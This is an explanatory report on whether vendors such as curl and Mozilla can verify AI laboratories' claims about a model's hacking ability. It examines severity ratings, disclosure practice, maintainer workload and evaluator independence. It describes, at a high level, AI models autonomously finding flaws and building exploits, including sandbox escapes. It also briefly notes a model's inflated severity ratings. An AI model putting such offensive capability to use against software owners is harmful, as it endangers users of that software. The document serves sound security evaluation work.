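# Affected software vendors as independent verifiers of AI capability claims

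## What do AI laboratories claim about hacking ability, and who can check it?

A capability claim is a laboratory's public statement about what its AI model can do. Some of the most disputed claims of 2026 concern hacking, meaning how well a model finds software flaws and turns them into attacks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model named Mythos Preview. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic ranked AI models above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

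Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted the maintainers of important software to have a head start on repairs, so it gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and seven other organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them makers of widely used software (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. In October, Anthropic began moving members into a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for access to its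 strongest models.

Almost everyone else had to take the April announcement on trust, because they could not run the model or see most of the flaws it had found. In Anthropic's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of documents they promised to reveal later. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public records that month and found 40 entries crediting Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly tied to Glasswing.

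### Some security terms

Suppose a program called Snapframe makes thumbnails of the photos people upload to a website. If it tints some thumbnails green, it has an ordinary bug. Now suppose it also copies each photo's caption into a slot in memory with room for 200 characters, without checking the caption's length. A longer caption spills into the neighbouring memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software break its security rules, because an uploader who should only be able to submit a captioned photo can tamper with the server. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability to cause a breach. In this case, it would be a caption whose extra characters are carefully chosen to make the server run the attacker's commands. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, because most overlong captions would only crash Snapframe, and modern systems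 have defences against the rest.

Severity rates the harm a vulnerability could do, usually on a scale from low to critical. It depends on where the software is used as well as on the code. Snapframe's flaw might well be critical on a public site that takes photos from strangers, but it hardly matters in a copy that one family runs on its own holiday pictures. A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so everyone who runs Snapframe can tell which flaw an update repairs.

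A finder who practises coordinated disclosure reports a flaw privately to Snapframe's maintainers, who are responsible for fixing it, and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's deadline is currently 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. This practice protects users, but it also means that a laboratory has to keep its best evidence secret when it makes its claim.

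### Five statements in one claim

The proposition that a model is very good at hacking is too loose to check as it stands. It breaks down into five narrower ones:

1. These flaws are real.
2. They are serious.
3. The model found them without much human help.
4. It does this better or more cheaply than earlier tools.
5. The ability is dangerous in attackers' hands.

Software can sometimes confirm whether a flaw is real. For memory errors like Snapframe's, a tool called AddressSanitizer flags the faulty access as it happens, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in their work on FFmpeg, a video library. Logic flaws are harder to confirm, because the code does something its designers never intended, such as letting a user skip the login, and no tool can look up those intentions. Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose their near-perfect check in such cases.

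Rating a flaw's severity always takes judgement. One of the three finds highlighted in the April announcement was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which the technical post rates below critical and describes as unlikely to be easy to exploit. For the thousands of finds they could not describe, Carlini and colleagues offered a sample of 198 reports, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Anthropic's May progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They accepted 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. About three in eight were therefore either not real or less severe than the model had rated them. That is a much larger share than the April sample would suggest, though the two samples may differ in make-up.

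Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no person took part after the initial request. Their harness, the software that gives a model tools and filters its findings, put the target program in an isolated container and asked the model, in a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model worked on separate files, and a final copy filtered out trivial finds. By this definition, the model was fully autonomous in finding a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and writing an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of a server. One of the browser attacks was only partly autonomous, because the researchers worked with the model to make its initial exploit more severe. A vendor could not tell from the finished bug reports which of these attacks involved human help.

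The fourth statement needs a comparison. Anthropic's most striking one concerns flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked page. A thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

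The danger depends more on a model's ability to develop exploits than on its ability to find vulnerabilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned in testing by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack. The harm would also depend on who gets hold of such a model, how well the targets defend themselves and how quickly they install fixes.

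### Who can check which statement

Five groups can each check some of the claims AI laboratories make about hacking ability. Affected vendors are the companies or projects whose software contains the reported flaws, including unpaid open-source projects.

| Checker | Real? | Serious? | Little human help? | Better or cheaper? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected vendors | Yes, in their own code | Yes, in their own code | Only if they run the model | Only if they run it beside other tools | In part |
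| Firms the laboratory pays | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Government institutes | No | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Benchmark makers | No | No | Yes | Yes, for exploits | In part |
| Outside data analysts | In part, from public records | In part | No | In part | In part |

A vendor knows what its program should do and how people use it, which is most of what one needs to judge whether a flaw is real and serious. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. A vendor that only receives a report learns little about how the model produced it, but vendors inside Glasswing can learn more. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, with a false positive rate that its team considered better than human testers'. Vendors' assessments of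 the model differ. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged the model equal to elite human researchers, while the lead maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, saw no improvement over earlier scanners.

Anthropic hires six outside security firms to reproduce findings and reassess their severity before many of the reports go out. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings from its Claude models and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will not fix, both of which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts as true positives. A maintainer might decline to fix a bug because it lies outside the project's threat model, its statement of which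 attackers and misuses the software should withstand. A hired firm can confirm that Snapframe's caption overflows, but it is less able than the maintainer to know whether anyone runs Snapframe on strangers' photos.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests, using hacking puzzles and simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the policy group IAPS. The targets had almost no defences. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*,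 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Tests on simulated networks, however well defended, also cannot show whether the flaws that Anthropic reported to FFmpeg or FreeBSD are real.

Benchmarks have a similar gap, because they don't test whether a model can find flaws. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym has 898 from that engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. Both give the model a description of the flaw and score the exploit it builds. The result for exploits is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

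Data analysts don't need anyone's permission because they work from public records, but those records are hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs at 21 large organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search for flaws, so analysts cannot tell from the count whether better models or greater effort caused the rise. Epoch AI notes that the count also omits flaws that are still secret.

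VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, takes this as a sign that the talk of danger is not justified. That conclusion seems premature, because Anthropic told the maintainers first and the programme was meant to keep attackers from using the flaws. The count is also weak evidence of what attackers could do with the model itself.

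### Three kinds of independence

People call several of these checkers independent, and they can mean at least three things by it.

One is financial independence from the laboratory. The six security firms lack it. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but the firms have an interest in keeping the laboratory as a client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and audit jobs. They also call for new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

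Another is independence from the laboratory's control over access and publication. AISI is a government body, yet it could test Mythos Preview in April only because Anthropic let it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Researchers who probe a model uninvited may lose access or face legal threats, according to the literature that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a developer should not control the evaluator's notes and records too tightly.

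Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI explains that people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because some early tests used a weaker internal checkpoint. The problem persists after public release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers tried Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public sibling of a later Mythos model, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

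The last is independence from any stake in the answer, and it is the hardest to establish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts of interest as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. A verifier can also have a stake without any tie to the laboratory. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security vendors have a rational incentive to stress how severe a new development could be. An affected vendor has a stake because every serious flaw it confirms is in its own product, and some vendors also receive credits or donations from Anthropic.

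An open-source maintainer outside Glasswing can have the first two kinds of independence in full. They can take an unsolicited report, reproduce the flaw and publish a verdict without Anthropic's money or permission. General auditors are outside evaluators, such as AISI and the benchmark makers, who test a model across many tasks and do not own the software under attack. They usually need the laboratory's cooperation to test an unreleased model. With that cooperation, they can watch the model work and compare it with others. The remaining questions are whether affected vendors are better placed than general auditors to verify a laboratory's claim, for which of the five statements, and how far the vendors' stake in the answer should count against them.

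## How does a software maintainer judge a reported vulnerability?

Vendors are best placed to check two of the five statements in a hacking claim: that the flaws are real and that they are serious. The value of their verdicts depends on how they reach them. The process is easiest to follow at curl, because its maintainers publish every report they have handled, valid or not, and its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the work nearly every week.

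### One report, step by step

Suppose an AI tool finds that a malicious server can corrupt curl's memory by sending an overlong reply, but only if the user has switched on a rarely used option for an old protocol. The person running the tool thinks the flaw is high severity. Under curl's disclosure policy, such a report goes to HackerOne, a website that shows it privately to a handful of trusted maintainers. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that one of them usually answered within the hour in 2025.

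The maintainers can then question the reporter, which nobody outside the private thread can do. This helps less than it used to, because many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions, Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The reports have also become harder to read. Stenberg (2026) complains in *ignore the slop* that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so a tired maintainer can easily miss the sentence that matters.

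Next the team tries to reproduce the flaw, preferably in the latest release and the current development code. This step used to expose many fake reports. One AI-written report that Stenberg (2026) examined in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* blamed a function that did not exist and included an invented debugger session. Such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and AI tools now often supply a working test case. When the test case doesn't work, a maintainer knows which build settings and platforms to try. Even so, a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may depend on timing or on a machine the team doesn't have.

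In the example, the test case corrupts curl's memory, so there is a bug. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on what the maintainers promise users, and their disclosure policy lists many things they don't promise. If the server could only crash curl, the maintainers would probably not count the flaw, because a malicious server can do similar harm by stalling and applications should cope with crashes. They would usually also reject a flaw that appears only when a program uses curl's library in an undocumented way. Flaws in curl's test code don't count either. The overlong reply qualifies as a vulnerability because it comes from a stranger's server and does worse than crash the program.

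Knowing what the code is meant to do matters most in judging a report. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report sent to curl in November by Anthropic's scanning service that got this backwards, and whose proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But a vendor also has the most room to be wrong or self-serving about intended behavior, since the same people write the rules and apply them. The curl team concedes in its policy that people can disagree about what the documentation means. In spring 2026, the team traced several reports to unclear documentation, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, one of his weekly emails.

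A real vulnerability may already have been reported, because many people now run similar tools on the same code. The maintainers therefore search for earlier reports of the same flaw. An outsider can't search fully because some earlier reports are still secret. Two overlong replies may also crash curl in the same place for different reasons, and a maintainer who closes one report as a duplicate of the other would then leave a flaw unfixed.

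The severity rating will probably disappoint the reporter in the example. At curl, a high rating means that the problem is serious in itself and not hard to trigger. A flaw that depends on a rarely used option is more likely to be rated low. Curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021 when Stenberg (2026) announced a third in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The team does not use CVSS, a common formula that turns facts about a flaw into a score out of ten. Stenberg argues that its members judge better without a calculator because they are "intimately familiar with the code base and how it is used". That seems right about the code, but the maintainers must partly guess how people use it, because curl has many billions of installations, most of them inside other companies' products.

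Ratings can change within hours. *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records that on a Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then decided it was just a bug. Rating a flaw too low is worse than rating it too high, because the team handles minor flaws in public. On curl's mailing list, Daniel Gustafsson, another maintainer, warned that they might publish a flaw as low severity when it should have been rated high, and Stenberg (2023) agreed.

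The team usually drafts a first patch while it is still discussing the flaw, partly to check that it understands the problem. A low-severity fix goes through an ordinary public code change. For a high or critical flaw, the team keeps the fix in a private branch until at most 48 hours before the release. The usual risk is that the patch misses a similar mistake nearby. Soon after each release, outside researchers use their AI models to examine the fixes for such omissions.

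Finally, the maintainers write an advisory that lists the affected versions and the code change that introduced the flaw. They also assign the CVE identifier, because the CVE programme lets curl issue its own. A vendor can therefore shape the public records that data analysts later count, though it does not fully control them. If curl refused a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and somebody else could issue one. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, gives this as the reason the team has not stopped handling low-severity flaws.

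### Mozilla's grades

Mozilla also uses four grades for Firefox, but defines them differently than curl does. The table compares the definitions in curl's disclosure policy with those on Mozilla's severity page.

| Grade | curl | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A remote attacker can easily take over a system in a common configuration, with no login and no action by the user | Technically the same as high, but users face an ongoing or immediate danger |
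| High | Serious in itself and not hard to trigger | Could compromise many users during normal browsing |
| Medium (Mozilla: moderate) | Easier to trigger than low, but usually harmful only if something else also happens | Would be high, but needs unusual actions by the user or affects fewer people |
| Low | Truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger | Has clear security implications, but attackers typically cannot exploit it |

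Both projects consider some flaws too minor to rate for severity. Mozilla, for example, does not count a safe crash of the process that displays a web page as a security bug. It also caps the severity rating of some kinds of flaw. A flaw that requires the user to have opened the browser's developer tools can be rated moderate at most.

The two teams differ most in how they treat memory errors. Mozilla rates most of them high severity based on their symptoms alone. If AddressSanitizer, the tool that flags faulty memory access, reports that Firefox has written outside its allotted memory or used memory it had already released, the security team assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw. It generally does not build an exploit to find out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives two reasons: an engineer who tries to exploit a bug and fails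 may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, and the time is better spent finding and fixing more bugs.

This is a sensible rule for protecting users, since a needless repair does much less harm than a missed attack. It also makes the rating easy to check, because anyone with the test case and the tool can see the same symptom. But a high rating from Mozilla does not confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Mozilla points out that a single high or critical bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker still has to get past the sandbox and the operating system's defences.

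The memory error in the example would start at high in Firefox, though the rarely used option might lower it to moderate, while curl rates it low. A count of "high-severity" flaws across many projects therefore combines flaws rated by different standards. Ratings can vary even within one project. When Mozilla rewrote its definitions, it admitted that its staff had often assigned the critical rating inconsistently.

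### Why Claude and the maintainers disagree

Anthropic's public list of findings shows up to three severity ratings for each flaw, from Claude, the outside firm that reviewed it, and the maintainer. In September 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

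Garrity does not give the number of findings. Both percentages can be correct to one decimal place only if there were at least 117. If there were exactly 117, Claude would have rated 107 of them high or critical and the maintainers 60. The real number is probably in the low hundreds at most, because a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published advisory, according to Anthropic, and the list then showed only 202 fixed findings.

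These findings are not a random sample, for two reasons. First, when a maintainer decides that a finding is just a bug, there is usually no advisory and therefore no rating, so the comparison leaves out the sharpest disagreements. Second, Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings when it reports flaws to maintainers. Selecting findings with high ratings tends to pick out some that were rated too high by chance, so some of Claude's ratings would come down on a second look even if it had no general tendency to exaggerate.

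At least three things could explain the rest of the gap. Claude may rate flaws too high, it may lack information about how people use the software, or the maintainers may play down flaws in their own products.

Vendors protecting their reputations probably do not account for most of the gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'. The outside firms do not own the software, and Anthropic pays them, yet they also disagree with many of Claude's ratings. In Anthropic's May figures, the reviewers, nearly all of them from these firms, agreed with Claude's high and critical ratings for 69% of the flaws they accepted as real. In Garrity's comparison, the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The samples differ, so the 13-point difference is only a rough guide.

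There is some evidence that missing information is a large part of the problem. In *Not a Security Issue*, the software developer Andrew Nesbitt describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl's code. The scanners had read the project's disclosure policy, and they labelled a whole class of their results as real bugs that were not security issues under that policy. Garrity suspects that Claude judges generically and that a better prompt could improve this. In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, advises people to give their scanners the project's latest threat model. A useful test would be to have Claude rate the same findings with and without each project's threat model and see how much the gap narrows.

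Human researchers exaggerate too. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and finds that people are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Garrity's figures would be more informative about Claude if they could be compared with similar figures for reports people wrote without AI. Such a comparison may be hard to make now, because all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October 2026 involved AI to some extent.

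Vendors sometimes change their own criteria. In autumn 2026 the curl team raised the minimum for a low-severity rating, and Stenberg wrote that he personally aimed to reject more reports of flaws that harm no actual users. Many of these reports describe strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The change seems reasonable, but it affects what a confirmation rate means. The same report could count as a vulnerability in March and as just a bug in November, with no change in the model that wrote it. The new criteria can't explain much of the gap that Garrity found, though, because they changed the lower end of curl's severity scale and Garrity's comparison concerns the upper end.

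### Assessment in public

Until 26 October 2026, outsiders could read curl's reasoning only after the team had closed a case. That day, the project moved all reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The team would now ask the reporter in the example to post the overlong reply there. Only reports of flaws that might be of high or critical severity stay private until the fix is ready.

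Stenberg (2026) explains curl's procedure in *Scrutinize our assessments*. A maintainer tags each report as awaiting assessment, and anybody may comment. The team then replaces the tag with a rating of none, low or medium. Someone who disagrees can still object, and the team will reassess the flaw if the argument is convincing. When Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, curl posted each one as a separate public issue, so anyone can read the model's report and the maintainers' assessment.

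A reader who suspects that curl's maintainers are playing down its flaws can pick ten issues rated "none", run the test cases and dispute the ratings. This is an advantage over most other checks on a laboratory's claims. The maintainers have the final say on their ratings, but they have to justify them publicly to people who may know better.

However, this arrangement covers the less important part of the evidence. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most reports are now open. But a claim that a model is dangerous rests mainly on the few severe flaws, and outsiders still have to wait to see those. Attackers can also read the public issues, which gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk only for minor flaws. The team made the change because it could no longer cope with the number of reports, although Stenberg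 also hopes that outside comments will help the project "stay honest".

### What a verdict costs

In September 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week. In one week of April 2026 it received seven, and the team confirmed one of them. By late October about ten were arriving every day, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Earlier that month, 24 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, which *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) calls a record for one release cycle. Stenberg (2026) reports that the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by mid-November.

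Most reports do not end in a confirmed vulnerability. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports turned out to describe ordinary bugs. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic's service, 80% described ordinary bugs, and curl's team confirmed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate was below the year's average, partly because of the stricter standard for a low rating.

Other projects have seen similar surges. Robinson estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some were getting hundreds at once.

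Stenberg says it takes hours to days to reach a verdict on each report, and several people usually share the work. In 2025, curl's security team had seven members. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) reports that the maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, need 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report before they can start on a repair. At that rate, reading ten reports a day would take five to ten hours.

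Better reports take maintainers longer to judge. A maintainer could often dismiss an invented crash quickly, but a technically correct report about an unlikely combination of options needs careful thought. Meanwhile, finding flaws has become cheap. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take one engineer 1,780 hours, roughly a year's work, and cost about $128,000.

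Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures because they need more time to design patches. In principle, whoever runs the model could do more of the checking before reporting, and GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed the duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project (商傳媒). By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

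Filtering the reports helped the maintainers, who received a manageable number with suggested fixes. But it makes their confirmations less informative about the model. ImageMagick's maintainers can tell whether the reports they received were right, but not how many wrong ones the researchers discarded first. The more a company filters its findings, the more a vendor's confirmations reflect the skill of the people who filtered them.

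### When a project does not answer

The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) announced the break in *curl summer of bliss* so that the maintainers could rest after months of pressure. The team's silence that month was not evidence of whether a report was right, because a researcher who had found a critical flaw would have got the same response as one who had made up a crash.

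When maintainers choose which reports to read first, a lack of reply is slightly better evidence of a report's quality. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation warns that reports without a working demonstration will get low priority. If a project answers the most convincing reports first, those left unanswered for months are somewhat more likely to be weak. They may also just be long, or concern code that only one overworked person understands.

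Anthropic reports that by 2 November 2026 it had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, of which they had responded to 3,635 and patched 629. Anthropic counts any reply as an acknowledgement, so a response doesn't mean the maintainer confirmed the vulnerability. The number of patches is the firmest of these figures, and Anthropic recommends it as a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' confirmations. But only 12% of the findings have been patched, and the totals don't show how many of the rest are wrong and how many are waiting for a maintainer to have time.

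Counting unanswered reports as either successes or failures would be misleading. Suppose a laboratory sends 100 reports, and the maintainers confirm 40, reject 10 and leave 50 unanswered. The laboratory could advertise a confirmation rate of 80% by counting only the answered reports, while a critic could count all 100 and get 40%. If the maintainers judged correctly, between 40% and 90% of the reports are valid. Paying a maintainer to assess a small random sample of the unanswered reports could narrow that range.

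A laboratory can also cause the maintainers' silence by sending reports faster than they can read them. Its claim is then harder to check, because the people who know the software best don't have time to review the reports.

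## What did the maintainers of Firefox and curl conclude about Mythos Preview?

Mozilla and the curl team both received findings from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, checked them and published their conclusions. On 21 April, Mozilla judged the model to be as good as the best human security researchers. On 11 May, curl's Daniel Stenberg concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. The two teams had used the model in different ways on very different code.

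### Anthropic's first reports to Mozilla

Mozilla's dealings with Anthropic began with an older model. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted a harder test. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe collecting old Firefox CVEs and asking the next model, Opus 4.6, to reproduce them. It reproduced a high percentage, but its training data might have included information about some of those flaws. The researchers therefore turned to the current version of Firefox, where nobody could have reported the flaws before.

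After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the error and sent it to Mozilla with a patch that Claude had written. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. A Mozilla researcher got in touch, looked at a few more confirmed flaws, and encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. In two weeks Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports.

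Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes went into Firefox 148, which SC Media dates to 24 February. The remaining 90 or so reports described ordinary bugs such as crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Only a fifth of the reports were vulnerabilities, but that share is a poor measure of the model's judgement because Mozilla had asked for unfiltered results.

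Mozilla was pleased with the bug reports it received. Its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* explains that each report came with a minimal test case, so engineers could reproduce the problem quickly, and that they began fixing the bugs within hours. Some of the minor findings were the kind Mozilla usually catches by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks. The model also found classes of logic errors that the fuzzers had missed.

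### Mozilla runs the model itself

Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky parts of its code and point out flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. After fixing the first flaws from Anthropic's February batch, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. The harness tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Because the model can run the test case, it can discard wrong guesses.

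Mozilla's engineers first gave Opus 4.6 the narrow task of finding ways out of the sandbox that confines a web page. They watched the model work and adjusted the prompts. Once that went well, they ran many copies on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. They also had to build tools to remove duplicate reports, track bugs and get the fixes to users. Mozilla stresses that this took many rounds of adjustment with the Firefox engineers who received the reports, and that another project could not simply copy the result.

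With the system in place, Mozilla could easily swap in an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, contained fixes for 271 bugs that the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, though a high rating doesn't prove that a bug was exploitable. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, so 271 was roughly a year's work. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

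Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with the release, reports that Mozilla's staff found Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, whose work they have spent years analyzing. They had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. They had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

This is an informed judgement about the kinds of flaw the model can find. It doesn't show how many flaws the model misses, because Mozilla did not have human experts review the same code for comparison. Mozilla also predicts in the announcement that defenders can now find all the defects in their software, which the evidence does not support. A couple of weeks later, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

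The 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview and the 22 found with Opus 4.6 came from different setups, so the counts don't show that the newer model was twelve times better. Anthropic ran the older model for two weeks with its own tools, while Mozilla ran the newer one with a harness built for Firefox. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses for the change.

Mozilla's account of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April allows a fairer comparison. The total includes the 271 Mythos Preview bugs, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla's own staff found. Mozilla divides those 111 roughly into thirds: Mythos Preview bugs that it fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found with the same harness, and bugs from fuzzing and other methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of April's fixes and the other models for about 37. That looks like a large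 lead on the same harness, but Mozilla did not publish how long it ran each model, and it had already used the older ones to find easier bugs. Monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the big release.

### Three credits for 271 bugs

Firefox 150's public security advisory gives a very different impression. It lists 43 CVEs, of which only three credit Anthropic's researchers "using Claude", one rated high and two moderate (Mozilla, 2026). Mozilla later published a breakdown showing that two thirds of the 271 bugs were rated high. Before that, SecurityWeek had reasonably inferred in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many of them were probably minor or did not qualify for a CVE.

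The gap comes from how Mozilla assigns CVEs. A vulnerability reported by an outsider normally gets its own CVE, while those found by Mozilla's staff are bundled under shared ones. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview itself, so it treated the results as internal finds. Firefox 150 has three such bundles, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs, and the advisory credits them to Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team.

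The bundles add up to 316 bugs, 45 more than Mozilla announced, because they also include bugs that its staff found by other means. The three CVEs that name Anthropic are separate and cover flaws that Anthropic's own researchers had reported a couple of months earlier. An analyst who counted credits would have found three flaws for Anthropic, none of them from the work that Mozilla was announcing.

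The public can count the bugs in the bundles, but the advisory does not show which tool found each bug. Readers depend on Mozilla's own records for the figure of 271 and the split by severity.

Mozilla did let outsiders check a sample. It normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but in May it opened twelve of them early. One describes a 15-year-old bug in the HTML element that captions a group of form fields, and another describes a 20-year-old bug in a feature for transforming XML documents. A third contains a very small test case that overflows a counter by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, a bug that fuzzers had missed for years. Several of the twelve are sandbox escapes, which require an attacker to have already taken over the confined process through another flaw.

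An expert can use the twelve reports to judge how hard such bugs were to find. The reports are a weak basis for estimates about the rest, because Mozilla chose them from different parts of the browser and called the selection "somewhat arbitrary". Mozilla had also used several models by then, and did not identify in its list which model found each bug.

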